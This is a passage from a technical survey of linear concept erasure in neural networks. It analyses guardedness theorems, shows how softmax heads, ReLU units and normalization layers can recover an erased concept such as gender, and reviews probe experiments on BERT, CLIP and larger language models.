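The Cramér-Wold argument and Proposition 4.4 both fail when the groups are unbalanced. When one value of $Z$ is common, a linear rule has an advantage over always guessing that value only if some half-space contains more examples of the rare value than of the common one. The groups can differ a great deal before that happens. In the chest radiographs of He and colleagues, 1,423 of the 19,237 images show a chest tube. Of those, 1,253 also show pneumothorax, as do 1,943 images without a tube. Suppose a representation contained only the correct diagnosis. Guessing "tube" whenever there is pneumothorax would be right for 89.0% of the images, and always guessing "no tube" would be right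 for 92.6%. No linear rule on this representation has any advantage, so the representation has accuracy-based guardedness at every positive $\varepsilon$. But a classifier that outputs the diagnosis has an independence gap of 1.54.

Theorem 3.2 remains true for unbalanced groups, but its conclusion is weaker because it also measures leakage by accuracy, and by that measure this classifier would leak nothing. Giving each group the same total weight fixes this by making accuracy the average of the accuracies within the two groups. Both arguments then apply again.

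### The two-class experiment on biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the two-class case on the Bias in Bios vectors, which they reduced to 256 dimensions before removing gender with RLACE. After the removal, log-linear probes for gender scored within 2 points of majority accuracy. They drew 15 random pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse or journalist and surgeon, and for each pair compared three estimates of V-information about gender on held-out biographies.

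The baseline estimate came from a log-linear model that predicted gender from the original vectors. The other two, described in the previous section, measured the leakage through an ordinarily trained profession classifier and through an adversarial one trained only to reveal gender. Because RLACE works against conventional log-linear models, the researchers rounded the probabilities to $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$ only after training. They repeated the comparison for a range of values of $\delta$.

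The original vectors yielded high V-information at some values of $\delta$. The adversarial classifiers leaked less, though still more than zero, and the ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less than the adversarial ones. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the adversarial leakage to RLACE's imperfect generalization to new data, and conclude that RLACE provides decent protection in practice.

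That explanation is plausible, but it is not the only one. RLACE trains its eraser against a predictor that minimizes log loss, so a linear rule with a real advantage in accuracy could survive even on the data used to fit the eraser. The probes that produced the 2-point figure were also log-linear and could have missed such a rule. If 2 points were the true maximum, Theorem 3.2 would cap the leakage through any two-class classifier at $0.02 \times \log_2 9$, or about 0.06 bits, for $\delta = 0.9$. For this cap to apply to a given pair of professions, the 2-point maximum would also have to hold among the biographies of those two professions, because guardedness over all professions does not guarantee guardedness within a subgroup.

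## A softmax classifier with many classes

Many classifiers choose among more than two labels. A biography in Bias in Bios can belong to any of 28 professions, and a language model picks its next token from tens of thousands. The usual head computes one affine score per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. With two classes, this is the linear classifier of the previous section. With three or more, the head can completely recover a linearly erased concept.

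### The linear-head fallacy

Early work on erasure assumed that a network's last layer could not use an erased concept. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues treat a network as an encoder followed by one linear layer. They erase the concept Z from the encoder's output and refit the last layer on the erased vectors. Because that layer is trained only on guarded vectors, they conclude that it "cannot take Z into account when making its predictions". They list among the method's limitations that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the concept, but they treat the last layer as linear.

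*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) relied on the same idea less explicitly. The researchers erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's vectors, passed the result to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how the predictions changed. They write that if a probe scores at chance, the information "cannot be used by the model". Their probes were linear, so this inference holds only if the word-prediction layer can extract no more than a linear probe can.

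Ravfogel and colleagues identified the flaw themselves in the later paper on log-linear guardedness. The logits are affine functions of the erased vector, so each logit has the same average in every concept group. Softmax is not affine, and neither is picking the largest logit. Write $\theta_i$ and $\phi_i$ for the weights and intercept of class $i$. Class $i$ beats class $j$ where

$$(\theta_i - \theta_j)^{\top}x + (\phi_i - \phi_j) > 0,$$

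which is a half-space. But to become the predicted label, class $i$ has to beat all $K - 1$ other classes, so its region is an intersection of $K - 1$ half-spaces. With two classes that is a single half-space, as Theorem 3.2 requires. With three or more it can be a wedge, a band or a closed box, and no single linear rule can test whether a point lies in one of those.

The INLP paper defines guardedness to mean that no linear classifier predicts $Z$ better than the majority guess. For balanced groups, this definition is strong enough to protect the output of any head, because by the Cramér-Wold argument it implies that the representation is fully independent of $Z$. But no eraser satisfies it on real data. In a finite sample of distinct vectors with balanced groups, each vector belongs to only one group, so the two groups never have identical distributions. INLP stops when the classifiers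 it trains fail, which is a much weaker condition.

### Four classes on the four-point dataset

The four-point dataset has equal class means, so no log-linear model can learn anything about $Z$ from it. Ravfogel and colleagues place one class in each quadrant, with weight vectors

$$\theta_1 = \alpha(1, 1),\quad \theta_2 = \alpha(-1, 1),\quad \theta_3 = \alpha(-1, -1),\quad \theta_4 = \alpha(1, -1)$$

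for some $\alpha > 0$ and no intercepts. The logits at the four points are:

| Point | $Z$ | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | $2\alpha$ | 0 | $-2\alpha$ | 0 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | 1 | $-2\alpha$ | 0 | $2\alpha$ | 0 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | $2\alpha$ | 0 | $-2\alpha$ |
| $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 0 | $-2\alpha$ | 0 | $2\alpha$ |

Every logit averages zero in both groups, as linear guardedness requires, but the largest logit at each point belongs to the class of that point's quadrant, so the label identifies the quadrant. A second linear model can predict $Z$ from the label. It gives weight $\beta$ to classes 1 and 3 and weight $-\beta$ to classes 2 and 4, so it predicts $Z = 1$ with probability $\sigma(\beta)$ or $\sigma(-\beta)$. As $\beta$ grows, its loss goes to zero and the V-information of the label approaches one bit. The second model must treat the labels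 as separate categories, each with its own weight. If its input were the class number as a single quantity from 1 to 4, it would have to separate odd numbers from even ones, which a linear rule cannot do.

The softmax probabilities also leak $Z$, even without taking the largest logit. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of class 1 averages 0.395 in the group $Z = 1$ and 0.105 in the group $Z = 0$. The probabilities of classes 1 and 3 sum to 0.79 at both points with $Z = 1$ and to 0.21 at both points with $Z = 0$, so a linear rule on the probabilities recovers $Z$. A smaller $\alpha$ brings the two sums closer together, but they differ for every $\alpha$ above zero.

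Three classes are enough to recover $Z$ from the predicted class in this example. Let $u = x_1 + x_2$ and give the classes the logits $u$, $1$ and $-u$. The first class has the largest logit at $(1, 1)$, where $u = 2$, the third at $(-1, -1)$, and the second at both points with $Z = 0$. The predicted class therefore separates the points by $Z$, as the two cut-offs on a two-class classifier's score did in the previous section.

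### Theorem 3.4

Ravfogel and colleagues generalize the quadrant example to $m$ hyperplanes through the origin, which divide the space into regions. Hyperplane $k$ consists of the points with $\theta_k^{\top}x = 0$. They assume that all the data within a region share one value of $Z$ and that no point lies on a hyperplane. They show in Theorem 3.4 that for every $\eta > 0$ there is a softmax head whose labels have V-information about $Z$ above $1 - \eta$ bits, even if the representation is guarded against log-linear models. The maximum is the entropy of $Z$, which is one bit for a balanced two-valued concept and less for an unbalanced one.

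The proof builds the head directly. Call $s_k(x) = \theta_k^{\top}x$ the score of hyperplane $k$. Within region $j$ the sign of each score is fixed, so write it as $\iota_j(k)$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Create one class per region and give class $j$ the weight vector $\alpha\sum_k \iota_j(k)\,\theta_k$. Now take a point $x$ in region $j$:

1. The logit of class $j$ is $\alpha\sum_k \iota_j(k)\,s_k(x)$. Every sign matches its score, so this equals $\alpha\sum_k |s_k(x)|$.
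2. Any other class has the opposite sign for at least one hyperplane. Each hyperplane on which the signs differ contributes $-|s_k(x)|$ where class $j$ gets $+|s_k(x)|$, so the other class's logit is lower by $2\alpha$ times the sum of $|s_k(x)|$ over those hyperplanes.
3. None of the scores is zero, so class $j$ wins outright and the label identifies the region.
4. As in the quadrant example, a second linear model assigns each label the value of $Z$ in its region, with a loss as close to zero as desired.

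The ratio between the winning class's probability and any other class's grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases. (The paper prints this limit as 1, which is a slip.)

The proof does not use the assumption that the representation is guarded, so it works whether or not the class means are equal. It requires each region to contain only one value of $Z$. Hyperplanes through the origin cannot separate two vectors that point in the same direction, such as $x$ and $2x$. If all vectors that share a direction also share a value of $Z$, any finite dataset of nonzero vectors meets the requirement with enough hyperplanes. A softmax head can also have intercepts, in which case the hyperplanes need not pass through the origin and the proof works for any finite dataset in which identical vectors have the same value of $Z$. If some regions contain more than one value, the label still identifies the region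 and carries whatever information the region has about $Z$.

Taken literally, the preprint's theorem is false because it confuses the number of hyperplanes with the number of regions. The definition has $K$ hyperplanes and $M$ regions, but the theorem is stated for a $K$-class head, and the proof refers to $K$ regions. Two lines through the origin cut the plane into four regions, and ten hyperplanes in general position in a space of ten or more dimensions make 1,024. The four-point dataset needs only two hyperplanes, the axes, so the theorem would imply that some two-class head leaks almost a full bit, but the best two-class label on those points carries only 0.31 bits. The statement is correct and the proof works if the head has one class for every region that contains data.

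The construction uses one class per region, but fewer can be enough, as the three-class head shows, and sometimes far fewer. In the previous section's dataset of $d$ independent signs, where $Z$ depends on their product, each of the $2^d$ sign patterns occupies its own region. But the sum of the signs determines $Z$ and takes only $d + 1$ values, so a head with $d + 1$ classes, whose regions are parallel bands, recovers $Z$. For 768 signs, a head with 769 classes makes no errors, while no linear rule predicts $Z$ with more than 51.8% accuracy.

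Parallel bands also allow a calculation of how fast the two-class guarantee weakens. Suppose the groups are balanced and no linear classifier has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The probability of any half-space then differs between the groups by at most $2\varepsilon$. A band is the difference of two half-spaces, so its probability can differ by $4\varepsilon$, while the two outermost regions are half-spaces themselves. Adding up all $K$ classes gives

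$$\mathrm{GAP} \le 4\varepsilon(K - 1).$$

With $K = 2$, the bound is the $4\varepsilon$ of Proposition 4.4. The three-class head on the four-point dataset attains the bound, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 and an independence gap of 2, the largest possible. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, the bound exceeds 2 when there are 27 or more classes, so it does not restrict the gap for 28 professions. The bound does not apply to general softmax heads, whose regions can be wedges and boxes.

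### The experiment with 2 to 64 classes

Real embeddings may not fall into a few pure regions, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested how many classes are enough in practice. They again used the biographies, after RLACE had removed gender from the BERT vectors. They repeated the adversarial training of the two-class experiment, but gave the classifier 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 softmax outputs. They trained for 25,000 batches of 2,048 biographies, roughly 200 passes through the training set. Choosing the largest output isn't differentiable, so they trained on the softmax probabilities and switched to a single label only at test time, which they report did not increase the loss.

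Four to eight labels were enough to recover nearly all of the gender information. The evaluation used held-out biographies, so a head with many classes could not have succeeded by memorizing its training data. Gender must therefore follow a fairly simple nonlinear pattern in the erased vectors, one that a few intersections of half-spaces can capture. Leftover linear signal is an unlikely explanation, because a two-class head could have used it too, and the adversarial two-class heads recovered less gender information than a linear probe found in the original vectors.

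These heads, like the adversarial two-class ones, were trained solely to reveal gender. The experiment therefore shows only that heads that leak gender exist and that gradient descent finds them when the loss rewards leaking. For ordinary profession classifiers, the paper reports results only for pairs of professions.

Whether ordinary training finds such a head on the four-point dataset depends on the task. Suppose that each point stands for a profession, two of them held only by women and two only by men. Training a softmax head on the professions, starting from zero weights, produces the quadrant weights above, with $\alpha$ growing as training continues. This head classifies every profession correctly, and any head that does so reveals gender completely, because each profession is held by only one gender. If the task instead depends only on $x_1$, a head with any number of classes can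 ignore $x_2$, and its labels are then independent of $Z$.

### Measurements on ordinary heads

Several papers have trained an ordinary head on all 28 professions, though most measure something other than leakage through the label. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted one logistic classifier per profession to frozen BERT vectors and used the highest-scoring profession as the label. For each profession, they computed the true-positive-rate (TPR) gap, the difference between the shares of women and of men in that profession whom the classifier labels correctly. Erasure reduced the root mean square of the gap over professions from 0.184 to 0.095, and the gap's correlation with the percentage of women in the profession from 0.883 to 0.470. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* reports a gap of 0.109 and a correlation of 0.680 for RLACE, which removed a single direction.

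With ordinary heads, linear erasure shrinks the TPR gap between men and women in the same profession but doesn't close it. The remaining gap doesn't prove that the softmax has reconstructed gender, because guardedness over a whole dataset still allows gender to leak linearly within one profession, and that leak can also contribute to the gap. The labels can also reveal gender when the gap is small. For example, a perfect profession classifier has no TPR gap, but its labels still reveal gender to the extent that professions do.

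*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) evaluates an eraser designed to stop nonlinear predictors as well as linear ones. On BERT vectors of the biographies, it reduced the TPR gap from 0.157 to 0.046, a fall of 70%. A measure of demographic parity, which compares how often men and women receive each label whatever their true profession, fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147, or 28%. This measure probably fell less because the classifier still predicts professions, which are unevenly split between men and women. The TPR gap fell more than it did under INLP, which might mean that ordinary heads use some nonlinear gender information that linear erasure leaves behind. But the two experiments used different pipelines, and a stronger eraser also removes more of the other information in the vectors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

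### The output layer of a language model

The largest softmax heads in common use are the output layers of language models. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) gives the probability of the next token $y$ after a text $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's final vector for the text and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. This is a softmax head with one class per token. If four to eight classes can reveal gender, a vocabulary of tens of thousands has classes to spare.

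Theorem 3.4 uses weight vectors chosen to suit the data, whereas a frozen model's token vectors come from training on next-token prediction, before the eraser was fitted. Putting an affine eraser $x \mapsto Mx + c$ in front of the output layer is equivalent to replacing each $g(y)$ with $M^{\top}g(y)$ and adding a constant to its logit. The theorem shows that linear guardedness alone does not rule out separating the concept groups, but whether the resulting regions separate them in a particular model is an empirical question.

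Linear guardedness still fixes something about the token probabilities, provided no other layer stands between the eraser and the output. For two tokens $y$ and $y'$, the sum in the denominator cancels and the log-odds are affine in the erased vector:

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y' \mid x)} = f(x)^{\top}\big(g(y) - g(y')\big).$$

After an eraser removes gender, the log-odds of "she" against "he" have the same average over texts about women as over texts about men, and the same is true of every other pair of tokens. The average probabilities can still differ, and so can the share of texts in which "she" is more likely than "he". If the log-odds followed the distribution of $X$ in the previous section's one-dimensional example, both averages would be zero, but "she" would be more likely than "he" in 99% of the texts about women and 1% of those about men. That example is extreme and needs only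 two tokens. With more tokens, the groups can also differ in how often their texts' representations fall in regions that are intersections of many half-spaces.

How much a reader can recover also depends on how much of the output they see. Someone who sees all the token probabilities can compute all the log-odds, and these determine the erased vector exactly if the differences between token vectors span the space. This is possible because there are far more tokens than dimensions. A nonlinear reader of the full distribution can then recover everything about $Z$ that the eraser left in place. Someone who sees only one sampled token learns much less.

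*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) fits LEACE to a language model's hidden states and computes word probabilities from the erased vectors. For a word made of several tokens, it applies the eraser only at the first token and computes the probabilities of the remaining tokens from unedited vectors. The equality of average log-odds therefore applies only to first tokens, not to the probabilities of whole words.

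This limits what a null result in amnesic probing can establish. When Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from BERT's final vectors and word prediction barely changed, they concluded that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at that point. That conclusion follows only if the output layer could not recover phrase boundaries from the erased vectors, but a softmax over the vocabulary might be able to. They caution that their method removes only linearly available information. Nearly unchanged predictions are good evidence that the output layer did not need the component that INLP removed, but it may still depend on phrase boundaries in some other form.

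## Hidden nonlinear layers

Most of a network's nonlinearity lies in its hidden layers, before the softmax. A typical hidden layer computes many affine functions of its input, called pre-activations, and applies the same nonlinear function to each. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If an eraser precedes such a layer, the pre-activations are still linearly guarded because they are affine functions of the erased input, but the layer's outputs may not be.

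### A ReLU layer on the four-point dataset

Two hidden units are enough to expose $Z$ on the four-point dataset. Let $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$.

| Point | $Z$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

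Both pre-activations average zero in both groups. After the ReLU, each unit averages 1 in the group $Z = 1$ and 0 in the group $Z = 0$. The two units sum to 2 in the first group and 0 in the second, so a linear rule in the next layer can recover the concept.

For any ReLU unit, the size of the gap follows from the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \tfrac12(a + |a|)$. Guardedness makes the average of the pre-activation $a$ equal in the two groups, so only the absolute value contributes:

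$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(a) \mid Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(a) \mid Z = 0] = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[|a| \mid Z = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[|a| \mid Z = 0\big]\Big).$$

The unit's average output therefore differs between groups exactly when the typical size of its pre-activation differs. If the pre-activation is positive on all the data, or negative on all of it, the unit is affine on that data, so its average output is the same for every group.

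A unit with random weights almost always has unequal class means. If a unit has weights $(w_1, w_2)$ and no intercept, its average output on the four-point dataset is $\tfrac12|w_1 + w_2|$ for $Z = 1$ and $\tfrac12|w_1 - w_2|$ for $Z = 0$. These are equal only if one of the weights is zero.

No dataset in which $X$ and $Z$ are dependent is safe from every ReLU unit. Consider the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^{\top}X - t)$ within a group. As $t$ rises, this average falls at the rate $\Pr(w^{\top}X > t)$. If the two groups had equal averages for every $w$ and $t$, they would also place equal probability on every half-space, and by the Cramér-Wold theorem they would have the same distribution. So if $X$ and $Z$ are dependent, some ReLU unit has unequal class means. (The argument assumes that the averages are finite.)

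### The covariance term

For a smooth function $f$, a Taylor expansion gives an approximate answer that holds for many kinds of layer. Let $\mu$ be the mean that the two groups share, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $\mu$ (the Hessian), and $\Sigma_z$ the covariance of $X$ within group $z$. Near $\mu$,

$$f(x) \approx f(\mu) + \nabla f(\mu)^{\top}(x - \mu) + \tfrac12 (x - \mu)^{\top}H(x - \mu).$$

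Averaging over a group removes the linear term, because $x - \mu$ averages zero in both. The quadratic term averages $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma_z)$. Subtracting one group from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid Z = 0] \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}\big(H(\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0)\big).$$

If $f$ is quadratic, the expansion has no further terms and the formula is exact. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ on the four-point dataset,

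$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the formula gives a gap of 2. The product does average $+1$ in one group and $-1$ in the other.

For a hidden unit that applies a smooth function $g$ to the pre-activation $w^{\top}x + b$, the formula reduces to half of $g''(w^{\top}\mu + b)$ times the difference between the groups' pre-activation variances. The unit thus turns a difference in variance into a difference in means, which the next layer can use linearly. For a fixed length of $w$, the variances differ most when $w$ points along the eigenvector of $\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0$ with the largest absolute eigenvalue.

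The approximation works well only if the data lie close to $\mu$ relative to the scale on which $f$ bends. GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that BERT uses, multiplies its input by the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ at that input, and its second derivative at zero is about 0.80. With the pre-activation $\tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)$, the formula predicts a gap of 0.100, close to the true gap of 0.096, but with $x_1 + x_2$ it predicts 1.60 when the true gap is 0.95. ReLU has no second derivative at zero and is linear on either side, so it needs the absolute-value formula instead.

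### Equal means and equal covariances

When the two groups also have the same covariance, the second-order term vanishes, but later terms in the expansion can still separate them. Three independent fair signs $x_1, x_2, x_3$, with $Z = 1$ when their product is $+1$, make the smallest parity example of this. The group $Z = 1$ consists of

$$(1, 1, 1),\quad (1, -1, -1),\quad (-1, 1, -1),\quad (-1, -1, 1),$$

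and the group $Z = 0$ of the same points with all signs reversed. In both groups every coordinate averages zero and has variance 1, and every pair of coordinates is uncorrelated. No quadratic function has a different average in the two groups. The third moment $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2x_3]$, however, is $+1$ in one group and $-1$ in the other.

Let $s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ averages $\tfrac34$ in both groups, so it passes this dataset with its class means still equal. Adding an intercept changes that. $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$ averages $\tfrac12$ for $Z = 1$ and 0 for $Z = 0$. Three units recover the concept completely:

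$$Z = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s + 3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1).$$

At $s = -3, -1, 1, 3$ the right-hand side equals 0, 1, 0, 1, as it should.

Parity also shows that guardedness can survive one nonlinear layer and fail at the next. Suppose each hidden unit computes a quadratic function of its input. After one such layer, every unit has the same mean in both classes. But if one unit outputs $x_1x_2$ and another outputs $x_3$, a second quadratic layer can multiply them to get $x_1x_2x_3$, which is $+1$ for one value of $Z$ and $-1$ for the other.

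### Gaussian classes with the same covariance

If $X$ is normally distributed within each group, with the same covariance in both, then equalizing the means makes the two distributions identical, because a normal distribution is determined by its mean and covariance. $X$ is then independent of $Z$, so no later layer can recover any information about $Z$ from $X$. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical classification method, uses the same model of the data.

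This holds only if the covariances match. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where two normal groups had mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 3, a single cut-off on $x$ reached 62% accuracy. A hidden layer can compute $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and a cut-off on $|x|$ reaches 74%. With hundreds of independent coordinates like this one, a cut-off on the vector's length would separate the groups almost perfectly.

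Linear guardedness does not guarantee independence even when the data as a whole are normally distributed. Let $X$ follow a standard normal distribution and let $Z = 1$ when $|X| > 0.674$, which is true half of the time. Both groups have mean zero, but $|X|$ determines $Z$. This matters for kernel methods, which map a representation to a richer set of features and erase the concept linearly there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* notes that this yields independence only if the mapped features are approximately Gaussian. For a two-valued concept, the features have to be approximately Gaussian within each group, with the same covariance in both.

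### Normalization

Networks also contain normalization layers, which are easy to overlook because they seem only to rescale the data. Root-mean-square (RMS) normalization, which Llama and many other language models use, replaces each coordinate of a $d$-dimensional vector with

$$\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

The divisor depends on the input, so the map isn't affine.

Take vectors of the form $(x_1, 1)$. In the group $Z = 1$, let $x_1$ be 3 with probability $\tfrac14$ and −1 with probability $\tfrac34$. In the group $Z = 0$, reverse the signs of these values. Both groups have a mean of zero and a variance of 3 in the first coordinate, and the second coordinate is constant, so means and covariances agree. The root mean square of $(3, 1)$ is $\sqrt5$, so normalization turns its first coordinate into $3/\sqrt5 \approx 1.34$. The vector $(-1, 1)$ has a root mean square of 1 and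 stays as it is. The new class means of the first coordinate are

$$\tfrac14(1.34) + \tfrac34(-1) \approx -0.41 \quad\text{for } Z = 1, \qquad +0.41 \quad\text{for } Z = 0.$$

A logistic regression gains nothing from the original vectors, but from the normalized ones it can extract about 0.11 bits about $Z$.

In this example, a few long vectors on one side balance many short ones on the other. Normalization destroys this balance by giving all vectors the same length. The effect is much larger in the earlier one-dimensional example with common values of ±1 and rare values of ±99. Adding a second coordinate with the constant value 1 and normalizing the vectors moves the class means from zero to +0.98 and −0.98. Logistic regression can then find the accurate sign rule that it could not find before.

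Normalization is harmless if all the vectors already have the same length, as they do in the four-point dataset. Placing the eraser after one normalization layer doesn't guarantee equal lengths at the next, because erasure changes the lengths. Layer normalization, an older variant, first subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates. This step is linear, but the division that follows raises the same problem. If a language model normalizes just before its output layer, the equality of average log-odds from the previous section therefore holds only if the eraser comes after that normalization.

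### Nonlinear probes on linearly erased embeddings

Real embeddings can still contain a concept in nonlinear form after linear erasure. In the papers that introduced INLP and RLACE, nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender after erasure with those methods, on word vectors and on BERT's vectors of the biographies.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied LEACE to middle-layer activations from 13 larger language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased gender in Bias in Bios, the safety of chatbot responses, and sycophancy, using a separate dataset for each. For each model and concept, they fitted the eraser on 7,200 examples, trained a small neural network probe to predict the concept from the erased vectors, and tested the probe on 2,400 other examples. They also ran a version that, after LEACE, removed the two directions along which the groups' variances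 differed most. The table gives the probe's average accuracy across the 13 models.

| Concept | Always guessing the commoner class | After LEACE | After LEACE and removal of two covariance directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |

The last column shows a test of the covariance formula on real data. Removing two directions out of hundreds or thousands eliminated nearly all of the probe's advantage for sycophancy, about half of it for safety and about a quarter for gender. An important source of the leak is therefore differences in spread along a few directions, which a single hidden layer can convert into differences in means. Avitan and colleagues report that removing three or more directions did not reduce the advantage further. The remaining leak for gender and safety presumably has a more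 complicated form.

Linear information left by sampling error is unlikely to explain these accuracies. An eraser fitted on 7,200 examples in up to 5,376 dimensions can leave a substantial difference in class means on new data. But the probe was trained on the same examples as the eraser, where the class means are exactly equal, so it had no linear signal to learn from.

The averages hide large differences between models. On the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the probe predicted gender with 88.9% accuracy after LEACE. On the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, it got 53.9%, the same as always guessing the more common class. Yet some gender information must have remained in Gemma after LEACE, because the probe's accuracy rose to 60.6% when the two covariance directions were also removed. Removing directions cannot add information about gender, so the first probe must have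 missed information that was already there.

*Obliviator* reports a more striking failure of this kind. The researchers tried to erase gender with a single nonlinear encoder, and a neural-network probe then predicted gender from the encoder's output no better than chance. A support vector machine, another nonlinear classifier, predicted it from the same vectors with around 80% accuracy. When the researchers reduced the vectors' dimensionality and retrained the neural-network probe, it reached about the same accuracy. The original probe had been hard to train. The accuracy of any nonlinear probe is therefore a lower bound on what a nonlinear layer could recover.

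*MANCE* says that linear methods already solve sycophancy, but its results broadly support this only for INLP. After INLP, the probe's accuracy in most of the 13 models was within about one percentage point of what always guessing the more common class would give. After LEACE, the probe still reached 92.0% on Mistral 7B, where always guessing the more common class gives 55.1%. INLP removes many directions, which may also remove some of the nonlinear signal. The comparison also somewhat favours INLP, because the paper reports the INLP round that left the test probe closest to chance, within a limit on damage to other information. Even so, the probe's advantage after INLP averaged about 14 percentage points across all models and concepts, compared with 18 to 19 after LEACE.

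Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, found that a neural network predicts gender from unedited BERT vectors of the biographies with 99.4% accuracy. *Obliviator* tested INLP and several nonlinear erasers on similar vectors and reported the most accurate of ten probes. After the best of these earlier methods, probe accuracy for gender was still 8 percentage points above the 53.7% achieved by always guessing the more common class. INLP was one of these methods, so a nonlinear probe must still predict gender with at least about 62% accuracy after INLP. For race in a collection of tweets, accuracy was about 80% before erasure and 12 points above chance after the best earlier method.

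Two results on images seem to conflict. Avitan and colleagues used LEACE to erase each of the 40 CelebA attributes from the embeddings of CLIP, an image encoder. Their probe was then only 6.4 points more accurate on average than always guessing the more common class, and no more accurate for 16 attributes. Yet He and colleagues' nonlinear networks averaged an AUROC of at least 0.863 after LEACE with every encoder, including a version of CLIP. Two differences in method can explain much of this gap. Avitan and colleagues measured accuracy, and for a rare attribute such as baldness, a classifier can rank people well without being more accurate than guessing that nobody is bald. They also trained on only 1,200 images per attribute, while He and colleagues had many thousands. The higher figures better indicate what a nonlinear layer could extract.

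### The argument that networks encode features linearly

Defenders of linear erasure can accept all of these results and still doubt that they matter. Their reason, also given by Belrose and colleagues, is that networks often encode features in linear subspaces. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the later layers have learned to use gender information along a particular direction, erasing that direction removes the signal they rely on. A new probe can learn to use what is left, but the network's own weights were never trained to do so.

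This argument is weak if it means that linear subspaces contain all the information about a concept and that linear erasers remove them. The probes show how much information can remain after LEACE. Saillenfest and Lemberger test the idea more directly. They hypothesize that all information about a concept lies in some subspace, and search for an orthogonal projection that removes it. To bring the accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe on the BERT vectors down to 55.9%, they had to reduce the vectors from 768 dimensions to 150, and accuracy in predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. This result doesn't support the idea that gender is confined to a handful of directions. It also doesn't establish how many dimensions gender occupies, because a better search might find a smaller subspace to remove.

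Part of the remaining gender signal may be information about professions. If the erased vectors still form a cluster for each profession, a nonlinear probe can identify the cluster and guess the gender that is more common in that profession, even though the average vectors for women and men are the same. The probe can do this even if the network has no separate nonlinear encoding of gender. This link between gender and profession would also explain why removing gender from these biographies reduces accuracy on professions so much. The leak is just as much a problem for someone who wants predictions that are independent of gender, but it reveals much less about how the network represents gender.

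A concept can also be linear locally without being linear overall. On the four-point dataset, $Z$ increases with $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and decreases with $x_2$ when $x_1 = -1$. Each half of the data has a linear direction for $Z$, but the two directions are opposite and cancel in the overall means. Avitan and colleagues looked for something similar by comparing one overall direction for sycophancy with the directions they estimated around individual examples. The angles between them were large, which they interpret as a sign that the representation is curved. This evidence is suggestive at best, because noisy estimates in thousands of dimensions would point in different directions even if the true direction were the same everywhere. Sycophancy, their main example of a nonlinear concept, is also the one for which removing two extra directions worked best.

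The more defensible version of the argument is that nonlinear information remains, but the later layers of a trained network make little use of it. Nonlinear probes can't refute this, because researchers train them specifically to find the concept. But the claim doesn't follow just because the network never learned to decode the remaining information. A ReLU unit whose weights serve some other purpose will still convert a difference in spread into a difference in means, as almost all weights do on the four-point dataset. From that layer on, the concept is linearly available again, and later weights may pick it up even if training never rewarded them for doing so. How strongly they do so depends on the network.

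Anyone with concept labels and access to the activations can check the next hidden layer by running the erased vectors through it and comparing each unit's average output between groups. If the averages clearly differ, a linear predictor can use that layer's output to do better than a constant guess. If they agree, the layer's output is linearly guarded on those data, but the next nonlinear layer needs its own check, as the parity example with two quadratic layers shows.

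## Later layers of a frozen language model

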